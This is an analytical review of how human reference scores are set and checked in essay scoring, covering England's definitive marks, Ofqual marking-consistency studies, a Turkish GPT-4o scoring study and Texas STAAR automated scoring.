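The Rasch model can estimate only how severe a rater is compared with the others. Adding the same number to every rater's severity and every writer's ability leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as it did for rater B and the second school. Common essays can't help this time, because there is no rater outside the group to compare with. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point themselves, and the severity estimates don't show any error that all the raters share.

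In the ASAP results, all 11 language models were harsher than the trained human raters on all four sets, by about 19% of the scale on average. Without the human scores, an analyst who set the models' average severity to zero would have found some models lenient and others severe, and would not have seen that all of them were far too harsh.

Rules for flagging raters can have the same weakness. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest that a programme could flag the 2.5% of raters at each end of the severity scale. In a pool of 200, this rule would flag ten people whether the pool as a whole is accurate or a full point too generous.

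*LLM Judges as Raters* measures how harsh or lenient each model is relative to human scores, which makes the human scores correct by definition. If the people who scored the Brazilian practice essays were 50 points too generous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be 139 points too harsh instead of 189, and Llama 3.3 would be 80 points too lenient instead of 30. The 219-point gap between the two models would not change, so the models' scores alone could not reveal the mistake.

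## When one examiner sets the standard: England's definitive marks

In England's school examinations, the mark a senior examiner gives a sample answer counts as correct by definition. Most pupils take GCSEs at about 16, and many go on to A levels at about 18 or to the AS, a shorter course in the same subjects. Four exam boards (AQA, OCR, Pearson and WJEC) set and mark the papers, and the regulator, Ofqual, oversees the boards.

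A principal examiner is in charge of marking each exam paper. Team leaders work under the principal, and assistant examiners, who do most of the marking, work under the team leaders. Before marking starts, the principal, often with a few senior colleagues, decides the "definitive marks" for a set of pupils' answers. In *Marking consistency metrics*, a study for Ofqual, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) found that the exam boards keep no formal record of who decided each definitive mark.

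Assistants then go through standardisation, the boards' name for rater training. They mark a set of answers on their own, and a senior examiner compares their marks with the definitive ones. During live marking on screen, about 5% of the answers an assistant sees are seeds, which already have a definitive mark. If an assistant's marks on the seeds fall outside a set tolerance, they may get guidance or retraining, or the board may stop them from marking. Some boards also have two examiners mark a random sample of longer answers blind. Depending on the board, the pupil gets either the higher of the two marks or the more senior examiner's mark.

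### Why one person has the last word

The arrangement has practical advantages. When a school asks a board to review a mark, somebody must be able to settle the matter. Seeds also need marks on the first day, before assistants have marked enough answers to form a consensus.

Having one examiner set the standard also keeps marking consistent. Suppose assistants disagree about whether a clever essay that ignores half the question deserves 12 or 16 out of 20. If the principal examiner rules that it deserves 14 and everyone follows the ruling, a pupil's mark no longer depends on which assistant marks the script, even if the ruling is unwise.

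A principal who is severe with everyone does little harm, because the boards decide how many marks each grade needs after the marking is over and can lower the grade boundaries to match. Moving the boundaries can't compensate for a principal who is severe only with one kind of essay.

### How often pupils get the definitive grade

Rhead and colleagues used seeded answers to estimate how often a pupil gets the grade that the definitive marks would give. They had 11.8 million seeded answers and 600,000 double-marked ones, from 433 exam papers.

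1. For each question, find the average and the standard deviation of the gap between examiners' marks and the definitive marks.
2. For the whole paper, add up the averages and the variances (the squares of the standard deviations). This assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated.
3. For each possible total mark, use a bell curve to find the chance that an examiner's total falls in the same grade as the definitive total.
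4. Average these chances over all pupils.

The standard deviation of the gap was roughly proportional to the question's maximum mark, at about 12% of it. This shows why essay subjects do badly. The table compares two imaginary papers, each out of 60 with grades six marks wide.

| | Three 20-mark essays | Sixty one-mark questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gap for the whole paper | 0.12 × √(3 × 20²) = 4.2 marks | 0.12 × √60 = 0.9 marks |
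| Chance of the definitive grade, pupil in the middle of a grade | 53% | over 99% |
| Chance of the definitive grade, pupil on a boundary | 43% | 50% |
| Average for pupils spread evenly through a grade | 49% | 88% |

If the grades on the essay paper were twelve marks wide, its average would rise from 49% to 72% without any change in the marking. Rhead and colleagues also argue that the design of an exam might matter as much as the consistency of its marking.

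In 2015, physics examiners gave exactly the definitive mark on about 95% of seeds. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* put the chance of receiving the definitive grade at over 85% for a physics paper and about 62% for a history paper. Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* put it at just over 50% for English literature.

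Those figures are for single papers, and a GCSE or A level usually has several. In 2018 Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira updated *Marking consistency metrics* and estimated the chance for whole qualifications too, using 16.4 million marks from summer 2017. The middle column below covers all 453 papers in the data, and the last covers the 86 qualifications with complete data. Most of the figures in the last column come from reading a chart in Sherwood's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That's the good news…* (2019).

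| Subject | One paper, average | Whole qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Biology | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Economics | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Religious studies | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| English language | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| English language and literature (combined) | 0.45 | 0.52 |

English literature papers averaged 0.51, almost the same as in 2016. The figures for whole qualifications are higher than those for their individual papers, partly because a generous mark on one paper can offset a harsh mark on another. In every qualification, more than 95% of pupils could expect either the definitive grade or one next to it.

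Ofqual has considered using these figures to flag papers with unacceptable marking. The rules that Rhead and colleagues tried compare each paper with others in its subject. This is fair to essay subjects, but the rules can never flag English literature as a whole. Two of them would have passed an English literature paper on which only a third of pupils could expect the definitive grade, and the researchers acknowledged that people would find such a low threshold unacceptable.

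### Wrong grades and legitimate marks

Sherwood, an independent consultant, weighted each subject by its number of pupils and concluded that about one school exam grade in four is wrong. In GCSE English language, which has about 700,000 entries a year, more than a quarter of a million grades would be wrong. Even a script in the middle of the B grade in AS history had, by Sherwood's reading, about a one-in-three chance of getting a different grade if a senior examiner marked it again.

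Examiners can reasonably give the same script slightly different marks, so Sherwood does not blame sloppy marking. When the range of reasonable marks crosses a grade boundary, the script's grade depends on who marked it.

Ofqual's researchers agree about the range of marks, but they don't agree that marks other than the definitive one are "wrong", because an essay may have several legitimate marks and the boards' systems store only one. Rhead and colleagues therefore call comparison with a single definitive mark a relatively stringent test, and they expect the probabilities to be "somewhat higher" if the other legitimate marks counted as correct.

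This is a good defence of the examiners, but it is less reassuring for pupils. If 13 and 15 are both legitimate marks for an essay and the grade boundary is 14, neither examiner has made a mistake, yet two pupils with equally good essays can get different grades. Sherwood's figure is better read as the share of grades that a senior examiner's marks would change.

That share may be too low, because the data make marking look more consistent than it is. Sherwood describes the data as double-marked scripts, but almost 99% of the marks came from seeds, and boards tend to choose fairly unambiguous answers as seeds. Examiners can also remember a seed they have seen before, and some of them helped set the definitive marks that the board later checks them against.

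*Marking consistency studies* (Holmes, Morin and colleagues) avoided most of these problems. For each of 23 papers in seven subjects, Ofqual recruited up to eight of the examiners who had marked it live, usually the principal, two team leaders and five assistants. They all marked the same 100 scripts, which covered the same range of marks as the whole entry. Where the two methods covered the same papers, the standard deviation of the gap from the principal's marks was about a third larger than the estimate from the seeds. That increase would lower the average for the imaginary essay paper from 49% to about 39%.

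Part of the increase may have arisen because the examiners marked eight months after the live marking, with no seeds to keep them to the standard and no pupil's grade at stake. Holmes and colleagues think that the seeds probably understate the disagreement in live marking and that their own study slightly overstates it.

### When the examiners and the principal disagree

In GCSE English literature, examiners at each exam board differed from their principals in a consistent direction. On average, their marks were above the principal's by about 7% of the available marks at AQA and OCR, and below by 6% at Pearson and 3% at WJEC. On a paper out of 80, 7% is five or six marks.

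Holmes and colleagues offer two explanations. The examiners may have misunderstood the standard, or the principal may have drifted away from it in the intervening months. The scripts can't show which explanation is right, but under the boards' rules the principal's mark is correct either way.

The figures also leave out some of the disagreement. At the end of the exercise, each principal rated a sample of the other examiners' marking, and the researchers dropped the 24 examiners whose marking a principal considered problematic, 21 of them in English. The remaining examiners in English literature still differed from the principal by several marks.

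Team leaders marked only slightly more like the principal than assistants did, although they are more experienced and have probably discussed the standard with the principal in person. Their average gap was 6.6% of the marks, compared with 7.4% for assistants, and both groups were 2% more lenient than the principal overall. Evidently, either standardisation does not make examiners mark exactly as the principal does, or its effect does not last eight months.

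### One principal against many assistants

A 2019 study at Cambridge Assessment, the organisation that ran OCR, tested whether the principal's definitive mark was a better guide to a pupil's achievement than the average of the assistants' marks. It used 10,786 seeded scripts from 724 OCR papers taken between 2015 and 2018. Each script had a definitive mark and marks from at least five assistants, and a typical paper had 21 assistants.

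The researcher needed a measure from outside the paper and used the pupils' results in all the other exams they took that summer. The table shows how closely each kind of mark correlated with those results.

| Papers | Definitive mark | Average of the assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics (302) | 0.788 | 0.793 |
| Modern languages (33) | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Other subjects, including the humanities (389) | 0.744 | 0.771 |

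The assistants' average did better in every group, even though it included marks from assistants whom OCR later stopped from marking. Its advantage was largest in the subjects that require the most judgement.

The principals were still very good markers. One assistant's mark was noticeably worse than the definitive mark, the average of two was slightly worse, and the average of three was better. If one assistant's marks had a reliability of 0.67, a principal as reliable as the average of two and a half assistants would have a reliability of about 0.84.

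Using results in other subjects as the criterion leaves some room for doubt. Those results reflect general ability, and assistants may be more easily swayed by signs of it, such as fluent prose, while principals concentrate on what the paper is meant to test. The researcher thought this explanation fanciful. It is hard to rule out in English or history, but averaging many people's marks would produce a gain by itself, because it cancels their random errors.

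The comparison is a weaker test of a principal's personal preferences, because all the assistants on a paper had learned the same principal's standard. Any preference they picked up in standardisation would also affect their average.

The researcher recommends judging examiners against the average of the assistants' marks where possible. In the rare cases where assistants consistently reject a definitive mark, the average could replace it without the principal's consent. At present the board asks the principal to reconsider, and principals "can prove unwilling to shift their opinion". The change would improve the monitoring but not most pupils' marks, because usually only one examiner marks an ordinary answer, so there is no average to use.

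Some disagreement will remain whatever the boards do. Even the principal's marks and the assistants' average, the two best sources available, differ by about 3.3 marks on a paper of four 20-mark questions. The researcher concludes that more training or small changes to the mark scheme are unlikely to reduce the disagreement much. A large improvement would probably need a different kind of exam paper or more examiners per script.

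### What one trainer does to a reference score

An invented example shows what happens when the person who sets the standard has a personal slant. A slant here means scoring some essays higher and others lower than other qualified trainers would. Let $T$ be an essay's true score, the average over raters from all of those trainers. A rater's score is then

$$X = T + b + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is the slant that the rater learned from the trainer and $\varepsilon$ is the rater's own error. Suppose $T$ has a variance of 1, $b$ and $\varepsilon$ each have a variance of 0.25, and the three are unrelated. If trainer A trained both raters, $b$ is the same in both scores. The correlation between the raters, and the share of the variance in their average that comes from true scores, are

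$$r = \frac{1 + 0.25}{1.5} = 0.83, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25 + 0.125} = 0.73$$

If A trained one rater and B trained the other, the slants are unrelated and averaging halves their variance along with that of the raters' errors:

$$r = \frac{1}{1.5} = 0.67, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1 + 0.125 + 0.125} = 0.80$$

The raters with separate trainers agree less, but their average is closer to the true score. The table also includes two scoring programs. One gives every essay its true score $T$, and the other has learned trainer A's slant perfectly and gives every essay $T + b$.

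| | A trained both raters | A trained one, B the other | B trained both raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the raters | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| True reliability of their average | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Perfect program's correlation with the average | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Correlation of the program that copied A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The copy agrees with A's own raters much more closely than the perfect program does. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the raters' correlation of 0.83 gives their average a reliability of 0.91. The theoretical ceiling calculated from that is 0.95, which the copy reaches. A developer relying on these standard statistics would wrongly conclude that the copy could not be improved and that the perfect program needed more work.

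Adding more raters trained by A cannot raise the true reliability of their average above 0.80 (1/1.25), the level that two raters with separate trainers reach.

The size of the slant is a guess. It may be smaller in England, because several senior examiners often agree the definitive marks together and assistants don't follow the principal exactly. Most qualifications also combine several papers, and if these have different principals, the principals' slants partly cancel out. A small developer whose raters all learned from one person has none of these protections.

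### How to find a trainer's slant

Agreement among raters can't reveal an error they all share, so evidence about such errors has to come from people or measures the trainer has not influenced.

The most direct test is to have a second person train some of the raters, then compare the correlation between raters who shared a trainer with the correlation between raters who did not. In the example these are 0.83 and 0.67. The difference, multiplied by the variance of one rater's scores (1.5), is 0.25, which equals the variance of the slant. About 100 essays scored by both kinds of pair would usually be enough to detect a slant this large, but a smaller one would need many more. The test can show that the trainers differ but not which of them is right, and it fails if B learned to mark from A.

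Outside raters, such as examiners from another exam board, could rescore some of the essays. Their scores will correlate less well with the originals anyway, because they know the rubric less well. A more informative check is whether they consistently score some kind of essay, such as those with an unusual structure, higher or lower than the trainer's raters do. If they do, someone still has to read those essays against the rubric and decide who is right.

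Other measures of writing can help too, such as a second essay on a different topic, coursework, or the exam results the Cambridge study used. A slant that has nothing to do with writing ability weakens a score's correlation with these measures, but only slightly. If another measure correlated with true scores at 0.80, it would correlate at 0.68 with the average of A's two raters and at 0.72 with the average of two raters who had separate trainers. A small programme is unlikely to have enough essays to detect such a small difference.

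### Ofqual on software as an examiner

Ofqual does not allow software to be the only marker of a pupil's work. Its policy on AI, published in April 2024, takes what Ofqual calls a precautionary approach (Ofqual, 2024). Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026. Its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reposted by BATOD, a British association of teachers of deaf pupils, in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

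Williamson (2026) gives the reasons in more detail in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper published in January 2026. (This is not the Williamson behind the 2012 framework for automated scoring.) Ofqual's rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and AI brings risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Williamson does not rule out AI marking in principle, but finds that current evidence does not support a general case for it in high-stakes qualifications, and wants evidence specific to each qualification, its pupils and its types of question.

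Like the 2012 framework, the working paper requires more than agreement with human marks. A developer has to decide whether the software should predict the marks human markers would give, copy the markers with their flaws, or improve on them, because each aim needs different evidence. In the example with two trainers, the program copied A, which is an excellent result if the developer wants to predict the marks of A's raters but a poor one if the developer wants to improve on them.

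Appeals are another obstacle. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that pupils should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He also warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reported. A principal examiner can explain a definitive mark and take responsibility for it, even if it isn't the best mark.

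Ofqual is more positive about using AI to check human marking. In a consultation that closed in March 2026, Ofqual noted that the exam boards expect AI to play a greater part in their work. Software could check every script instead of the 5% that are seeds, and alert a team leader when an assistant's marks start to drift.

Such a check can find different things depending on how the developer builds it. Software trained on definitive marks would measure how far each assistant's marks are from the principal's, and it would treat the principal's slant as correct. Williamson notes that a general language model used without such training has not learned bias from human marking, though it may have other biases from the text it was trained on. It could therefore act as a kind of outside rater. It would be less independent if the principal wrote its instructions, as one of the two human raters did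 for the ten models that scored Chinese exam answers.

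## When the human reference is small: a Turkish study with one rating per essay

England's exam boards can check an examiner against definitive marks, blind second marks and the marks of about twenty colleagues. Researchers who test language models as essay scorers usually have far fewer human scores to compare against. In *Automated scoring in the era of artificial intelligence* (2025), Aydın, Kışla and colleagues had plenty of essays and well-qualified raters, but only one human score per essay.

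The essays came from 590 adults learning Turkish, from beginner to advanced level. Each had 20 minutes to write an email complaining about a tour. Twenty experienced teachers of Turkish scored the emails out of 10. They had all rated writing for a standardised Turkish test for at least five years, with regular training in applying the type of rubric it uses. GPT-4o scored the same emails using the rubric but no sample essays.

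GPT-4o's scores averaged 6.2 and the raters' averaged 6.1. The two sets of scores had a QWK of 0.72 and a correlation of 0.73. On 89 essays (15%), the two scores differed by more than 2.5 points, a gap the researchers consider large enough to require a third score.

By the 2012 framework's thresholds, the QWK just passes and the SMD, at about 0.04, passes easily. The third threshold compares human-machine agreement with the agreement between two human raters, so it can't be checked here because each essay had only one rating. Aydın and colleagues say their figures approach the reliability expected of two trained raters, but that expectation comes from other studies.

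They also report that the QWK rises to 0.76 when they exclude essays whose two scores differed by at least four points. This is weak evidence, because dropping the worst disagreements raises the agreement between any two scorers. Their analysis of the excluded essays is more useful. GPT-4o tended to give a zero to texts that missed the task, while raters gave them some credit. Raters also marked down some texts that they suspected of borrowing from the internet, but GPT-4o apparently did not penalize them for this.

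### Differences between the raters

Aydın and colleagues subtracted the human score from the machine score on each essay. The variance of these differences was 0.97 between raters and 2.04 among essays scored by the same rater, so 32% of the total variance (0.97/3.01) was between raters.

The average gap between a rater's scores and GPT-4o's varied across the 20 raters, with a standard deviation of about one point. GPT-4o scored every essay, so if it were simply too harsh, all 20 averages would have shifted together. If each rater had a random share of the essays, the variation reflects differences in the raters' severity. Two equally good emails sent to two raters would then get scores about 1.1 points apart on average, before counting either rater's random errors. These raters had years of regular training, so the result fits the earlier finding that training makes raters more consistent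 without making them equally severe.

The researchers do not describe how they divided the essays among the raters, so one rater's apparent leniency may reflect which essays they scored. GPT-4o seemed to mark down faulty word endings more than the raters did. A rater with mostly beginners' emails would therefore look lenient compared with GPT-4o even when applying an ordinary standard.

The paper's abstract describes the influence of rater effects as minimal, but this covers only the raters' gender, experience and self-described leniency, which together explained about 5% of the variation in the gaps. The raters still differed a great deal, for reasons the researchers did not measure. The largest measured effect, a difference of 0.74 points between women's and men's scores, could easily be chance (p = 0.13), as there were only 7 women and 13 men.

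### Human error or machine error

The larger part of the variance is harder to interpret. Write $e$ for the machine's error on an essay, $s$ for the rater's severity (positive for a severe rater) and $\varepsilon$ for the rater's slip on that essay. The gap between the scores and its variance are

$$M - H = e + s - \varepsilon, \qquad \sigma^2_{M-H} = \sigma_s^2 + (\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2) = 0.97 + 2.04$$

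Each essay has one human score and one machine score, so the scores give the sum of the last two variances but not the size of each. If the rater gave a 4 and GPT-4o a 7, either could be wrong. A second human score on some of the essays would make it possible to estimate the two variances separately, which is why PRMSE needs one.

The table shows three ways of dividing the 2.04 that fit the published figures, assuming the 0.97 is entirely severity and human and machine errors are unrelated.

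| Variance of raters' slips | Variance of machine's errors | Reliability of one rater | Rater's correlation with true scores | Machine's correlation with true scores | Essays on which two raters would differ by over 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 26% |

The study cannot show which row is closest to the truth. If it is the first, GPT-4o is worse than a single rater, and the 15% of essays with large gaps is slightly more than two humans would produce. If it is the last, GPT-4o is close to perfect and produces far fewer large gaps than two humans would.

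### More essays or more raters

Any correlation from a sample of essays also contains sampling error. The usual way to estimate it is Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation $r$ into a number $z$ whose standard error depends only on the number of essays $n$:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval. For a correlation of 0.70 on 50 essays, $z$ is 0.87 and the standard error is 0.146, so the interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.82, and the scorer could be mediocre or very good. For Aydın and colleagues' correlation of 0.73 on 590 essays, the interval is about 0.69 to 0.77.

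Even a large sample may not settle whether a program passes a threshold. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool that gives feedback on writing, compared GPT-4.1's scores with human scores on 640 essays by learners of English. The QWK was 0.68, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.72, which includes the threshold of 0.70.

These intervals treat every essay as a separate piece of evidence, which is too generous when 20 raters have scored about 30 essays each. A severe rater's 30 scores are all too low together. For the average gap between machine and human scores, the formula has to count raters as well as essays:

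$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.97}{\text{raters}} + \frac{2.04}{\text{essays}}}$$

| Raters | Essays | Standard error of the average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 590 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 5,900 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 590 | 0.11 |

For judging whether GPT-4o is too harsh or too lenient, the 590 essays provide about as much information as 57 essays each scored by a different person. Five times as many raters would have halved the error in that judgment with the same total number of scores, but ten times as many essays scored by the same raters would have made almost no difference.

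The average gap of 0.09 points therefore has a 95% interval of about −0.39 to 0.57. In SMD terms, the interval is −0.17 to 0.25, which extends beyond the 0.15 limit in both directions. GPT-4o matched the average of these 20 raters very well, but it might not match another 20 from the same pool. More raters would reduce this uncertainty but would not remove an error they all learned from one trainer.

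A single rater is the riskiest reference. Uto and Aramaki report how well the scores of 38 untrained people, who rescored ASAP essays for Uto and Okano, correlated with the original reference scores. The correlations averaged 0.70 but ranged from 0.37 to 0.81. If a researcher had used just one of these raters as the reference, a program that reproduced the original scores perfectly could have received any correlation in that range.

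### Sixty-five studies of language models

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 that compared language models' essay scores with human ones, including the paper by Aydın and colleagues. The reviewers recorded a QWK for 38 studies, a correlation for 22 and neither for the other five, which used different measures.

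The QWKs ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average, because some studies reported dozens of figures, some an average and some only the best result. This was sensible, since an overall average would mostly reflect reporting habits. Reporting only the best result also overstates how well a model performs. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts on 50 essays, and each prompt would reach a correlation of 0.60 in the long run. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best result would average about 0.72. Prompts tested on the same essays share much of their error, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still makes the model look better.

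Li and colleagues name "poor human ratings" as one possible reason for low agreement, but their review can't test this idea. They recorded each study's country, language, rubric type, writing task and model, among other things, but not how many raters it used, how the raters were trained or how well they agreed. They had also planned to record prompt engineering and fine-tuning, but dropped both because too many studies didn't report them.

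They also observed, perhaps relatedly, that studies using standard collections such as ASAP tended to report higher agreement than those using small sets of classroom essays. This could be because the standard collections have better human scores or a wider range of essays, or because the models' training data already included these public essays.

### What smaller references can support

Even a very small reference can support a negative finding if the raters agree well. Jackaria, Hajan and Mastul (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Rating of College Students’ Essays by ChatGPT*, used 20 essays from a class that one of them taught at a university in the Philippines. Three colleagues with over ten years' teaching experience had a brief orientation, tried the rubric on eight other essays and then scored the 20 independently.

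The average of the three had a reliability of 0.81, so a perfect scorer would have correlated with it at about 0.90. ChatGPT 3.5's agreement with it was 0.146. (The paper's table gives 0.146 and its text −0.146, but with 20 essays the sign hardly matters.) The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.55, well short of 0.90, so random error in the human ratings cannot explain the low agreement. The researchers' method might explain some of it, since they gave the model the essays as a batch and it skipped some in early trials. The study is evidence that this set-up scored badly, but it provides little evidence about how a better one would do.

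*Artificial intelligence as an automated essay scoring tool* (Uyar and Büyükahıska, 2025) uses 50 essays by only ten learners, who wrote five each. Three instructors scored every essay on the nine-band scale of the IELTS English test, and the researchers describe no rater training. The instructors rescored four essays because their scores were too far apart. The researchers do not report how well the instructors agreed, so readers cannot calculate a ceiling for the model's correlation of 0.30 with the instructors' average score.

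The reference does support one finding, that GPT-4o mini scored lower than these instructors, with a median of 5.5 against 7.3. It does not show whose scores were closer to the IELTS standard. The learners were in a class at level B2, roughly 5.5 to 6.5 on the IELTS scale, so the instructors may have been generous. The prompt also told the model that the writer was at B2, which may have influenced its scores.

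The researchers also suggest that the model struggles with descriptive and narrative essays. The correlation was 0.57 for analysis essays (interval about −0.09 to 0.88) and −0.16 for narratives (about −0.71 to 0.53). With only ten essays of each type, this difference could easily be due to chance.

*Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) has the opposite design to the Turkish study, with many raters and few essays. According to Aydın and colleagues, 37 teachers rated 20 essays by German pupils in grades 7 and 8. OpenAI's o1 correlated with the teachers at 0.74 and GPT-4 at 0.58. The confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.45 to 0.89 for o1 and 0.18 to 0.81 for GPT-4, so even if the teachers' ratings are excellent, they don't show that o1 is the better scorer.

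With two raters, the agreement between humans is uncertain. In the study of Chinese writing by Jiao and colleagues, the QWK between the two human raters was 0.57 on one of the four tasks and 0.87 on another. With 30 pieces per task, the intervals around these figures are roughly 0.26 to 0.77 and 0.75 to 0.94. The researchers note that on every task some model agreed with one of the raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other. But with ten models and two raters, each task gave 20 chances to exceed one uncertain figure. The human rater who prepared the models had also scored some of the sample essays in their prompts, according to *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025), which uses the same data.

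Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analysed the same essays with a method that divides the variation in scores among students, tasks, raters and their combinations. They found the human raters more reliable overall than the seven models they tested. The method treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool, and two people are a very small sample. The 95% interval for a variance estimated from two raters runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times the estimate. With 20 raters, as in the Turkish study, it runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate.

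### Raters who learned from the researchers

In small studies, the person who trains the raters is often an author. Bai and colleagues hired two expert English tutors to check the scores that GPT-4.1 gave to essays from their experiment, and first explained the protocol to them in a short online session. The tutors did not know which version of the feedback tool had produced each essay. Together they scored 96 essays, 24 of which both tutors scored. Those 24 essays give only a rough estimate of human agreement, since a correlation of 0.70 on 24 essays has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.86.

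A clearer case comes from outside essay scoring. *Are We on Course Yet?* examines schools' plans for supporting pupils with behaviour problems. The first author trained six graduate students until they agreed with that author on 80% of the items in two practice plans. A second student then scored 20% of the documents, and the first author scored some of those as a third rater. Agreement ranged from 75% to 97%. These figures show that the students had learned the first author's reading of the scale, but every check depended on that author's judgement, either directly or through the training.

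*Can artificial intelligence read our handwriting?* reports an agreement of 0.76 between ChatGPT and one of the researchers, the only human rater, on the legibility of 200 handwriting samples. The interval, from 0.70 to 0.82, reflects only the choice of samples. A second researcher had ChatGPT score the samples again a month later, but this tested ChatGPT's consistency, not the first researcher's. The study supports the claim that ChatGPT judges legibility much as that one researcher does.

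Tekin and Aydoğdu compared ChatGPT 3.5 with one outside rater on 59 essays. This design has a similar limit, because if the average scores differ, we can't tell whether the model was harsh or the rater lenient.

### A study with every essay scored twice

In *ChatGPT-4o as an automated scoring tool for writing assessment*, Karaçeper and Kıray (2026) collected 240 English essays by students at a Turkish university. Thirteen lecturers attended standardisation meetings, and two of them independently scored each essay out of 20. A third rater reviewed any essay whose two scores differed by more than three points. The researchers gave GPT-4o the rubric and 28 of the scored essays as examples, and it scored the other 212.

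The QWK between the two human scores was 0.913 (interval 0.883 to 0.943), while GPT-4o's QWK with their average was 0.221 (0.148 to 0.293). GPT-4o gave lower scores, averaging 10.3 against the humans' 14.5, which accounts for much of its low QWK. The correlation, which is unaffected by the difference in averages, was 0.53, still far below the 0.98 that a perfect scorer could reach against raters this consistent.

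Random human error therefore can't explain the disagreement, but habits the lecturers share could explain part of it. They gave the same total on 63% of the essays, which is high for a 20-point scale. Sixteen of the 20 points are for format, such as a hook, a thesis statement and a concluding sentence, and raters who have discussed in the same meetings what counts as a hook should agree about it. GPT-4o had to work that out from the rubric and 28 examples.

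### What to report, and the cheapest repairs

A small study should report how many raters there were, how many scored each essay, who trained them, and whether the trainer also wrote the model's prompt or supplied its examples. It should also give the average and spread of the human and model scores, the result for every prompt the researchers tried, and an interval that accounts for essays sharing a rater or a writer. All of this fits in a few sentences or a small table.

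Other fixes require more human scoring, but less than one might expect. The figures below are for a study like Aydın and colleagues', with 590 essays and 20 raters.

| Repair | Extra human scores | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Assign essays to raters at random | 0 | Keeps raters' severity separate from the quality of their essays |
| Have a second rater score 100 essays chosen at random | 100 | An estimate of one rater's reliability, usually to within about 0.1 |
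| Have all 20 raters score the same 10 essays | 190 | Each rater's severity, to within about 0.6 points |
| Have people with a different trainer rescore 100 essays | 100 | A check for errors that the raters share |

Double scoring 100 essays would give the most information for the extra work. It would add 17% to the scoring and would usually be enough to distinguish the first row of the earlier table, where GPT-4o is worse than a rater, from the last, where it is nearly perfect. The essays have to be chosen at random. The pairs of raters also have to be mixed, since scores from two people who always work together give no information about the other 18. A hundred essays is still well short of the 500 to 1,000 needed for a dependable PRMSE.

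A researcher with money for only one improvement could combine two by asking raters from another testing programme to do the second scoring. If the two groups agree well, both random error and the effects of shared training are probably small. If they don't, scoring a few more essays twice within the original group would help show which caused the disagreement.

Aydın and colleagues say they used one rater per essay to save money, and they recommend using more raters in future studies. They also published the essays with the scores and the raters' characteristics, so anyone with access to a few trained raters of Turkish could add more scores for each essay.

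## Texas state tests: human scores as training data, check and appeal

In spring 2024 Texas collected two human scores for each of about 290,000 randomly chosen essays and trained scoring software on some of them. The Turkish study, by comparison, had one human score for each of 590 essays. The Texas essays came from STAAR (State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness), tests that help determine whether students can graduate from high school, whether they need extra teaching and how the state rates their schools.

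Texas added many more written answers to STAAR in 2023, and in December of that year it began scoring them with an engine run by Cambium Assessment. Pearson manages the human raters. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year on human scoring. The system still depends on human scores, because Cambium fits the engine to them and the state checks the engine against them. People also rescore answers when a school disputes a result.

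### How an answer gets its score

The spring 2024 reading and writing tests had 16 short questions, worth one or two points each, and eight essays, one for each grade from 3 to 8 and one for each of the high school courses English I and English II. The Texas Education Agency's report on the season describes the scoring process.

1. Before the season, Cambium fits the engine to human scores from an earlier test. For the essays, this was a 2022 field test. One model predicts the first rater's score and another predicts the second rater's, separately for ideas and for conventions. The engine combines the two predictions into a total, just as the state adds up two raters' scores.
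2. Simple rules give some answers an automatic zero. An essay gets one if it is blank, has fewer than nine words, is mostly in Spanish, or copies at least 80% of its text from the passage or the question.
3. The engine scores the other answers, and the system sends about 10% of them to people at random.
4. The system also sends unusual answers to expert raters. Examples are an answer full of words that the engine has not met before and an essay on which the two models are more than a point apart.
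5. A further model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a human one. Answers in the lowest tenth go to people as "low confidence".
6. Raters do not see the engine's score, and theirs becomes the final score.
7. A few days after testing ends, Cambium refits the engine to that season's human scores from the random sample. The new version rescores every answer, and any answers that it newly flags also go to people.

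The table shows where the 9,690,388 answers went.

| | Short answers | Essays | All answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random check | 634,980 | 291,526 | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer | 103,508 | 118,963 | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 | 531,613 | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
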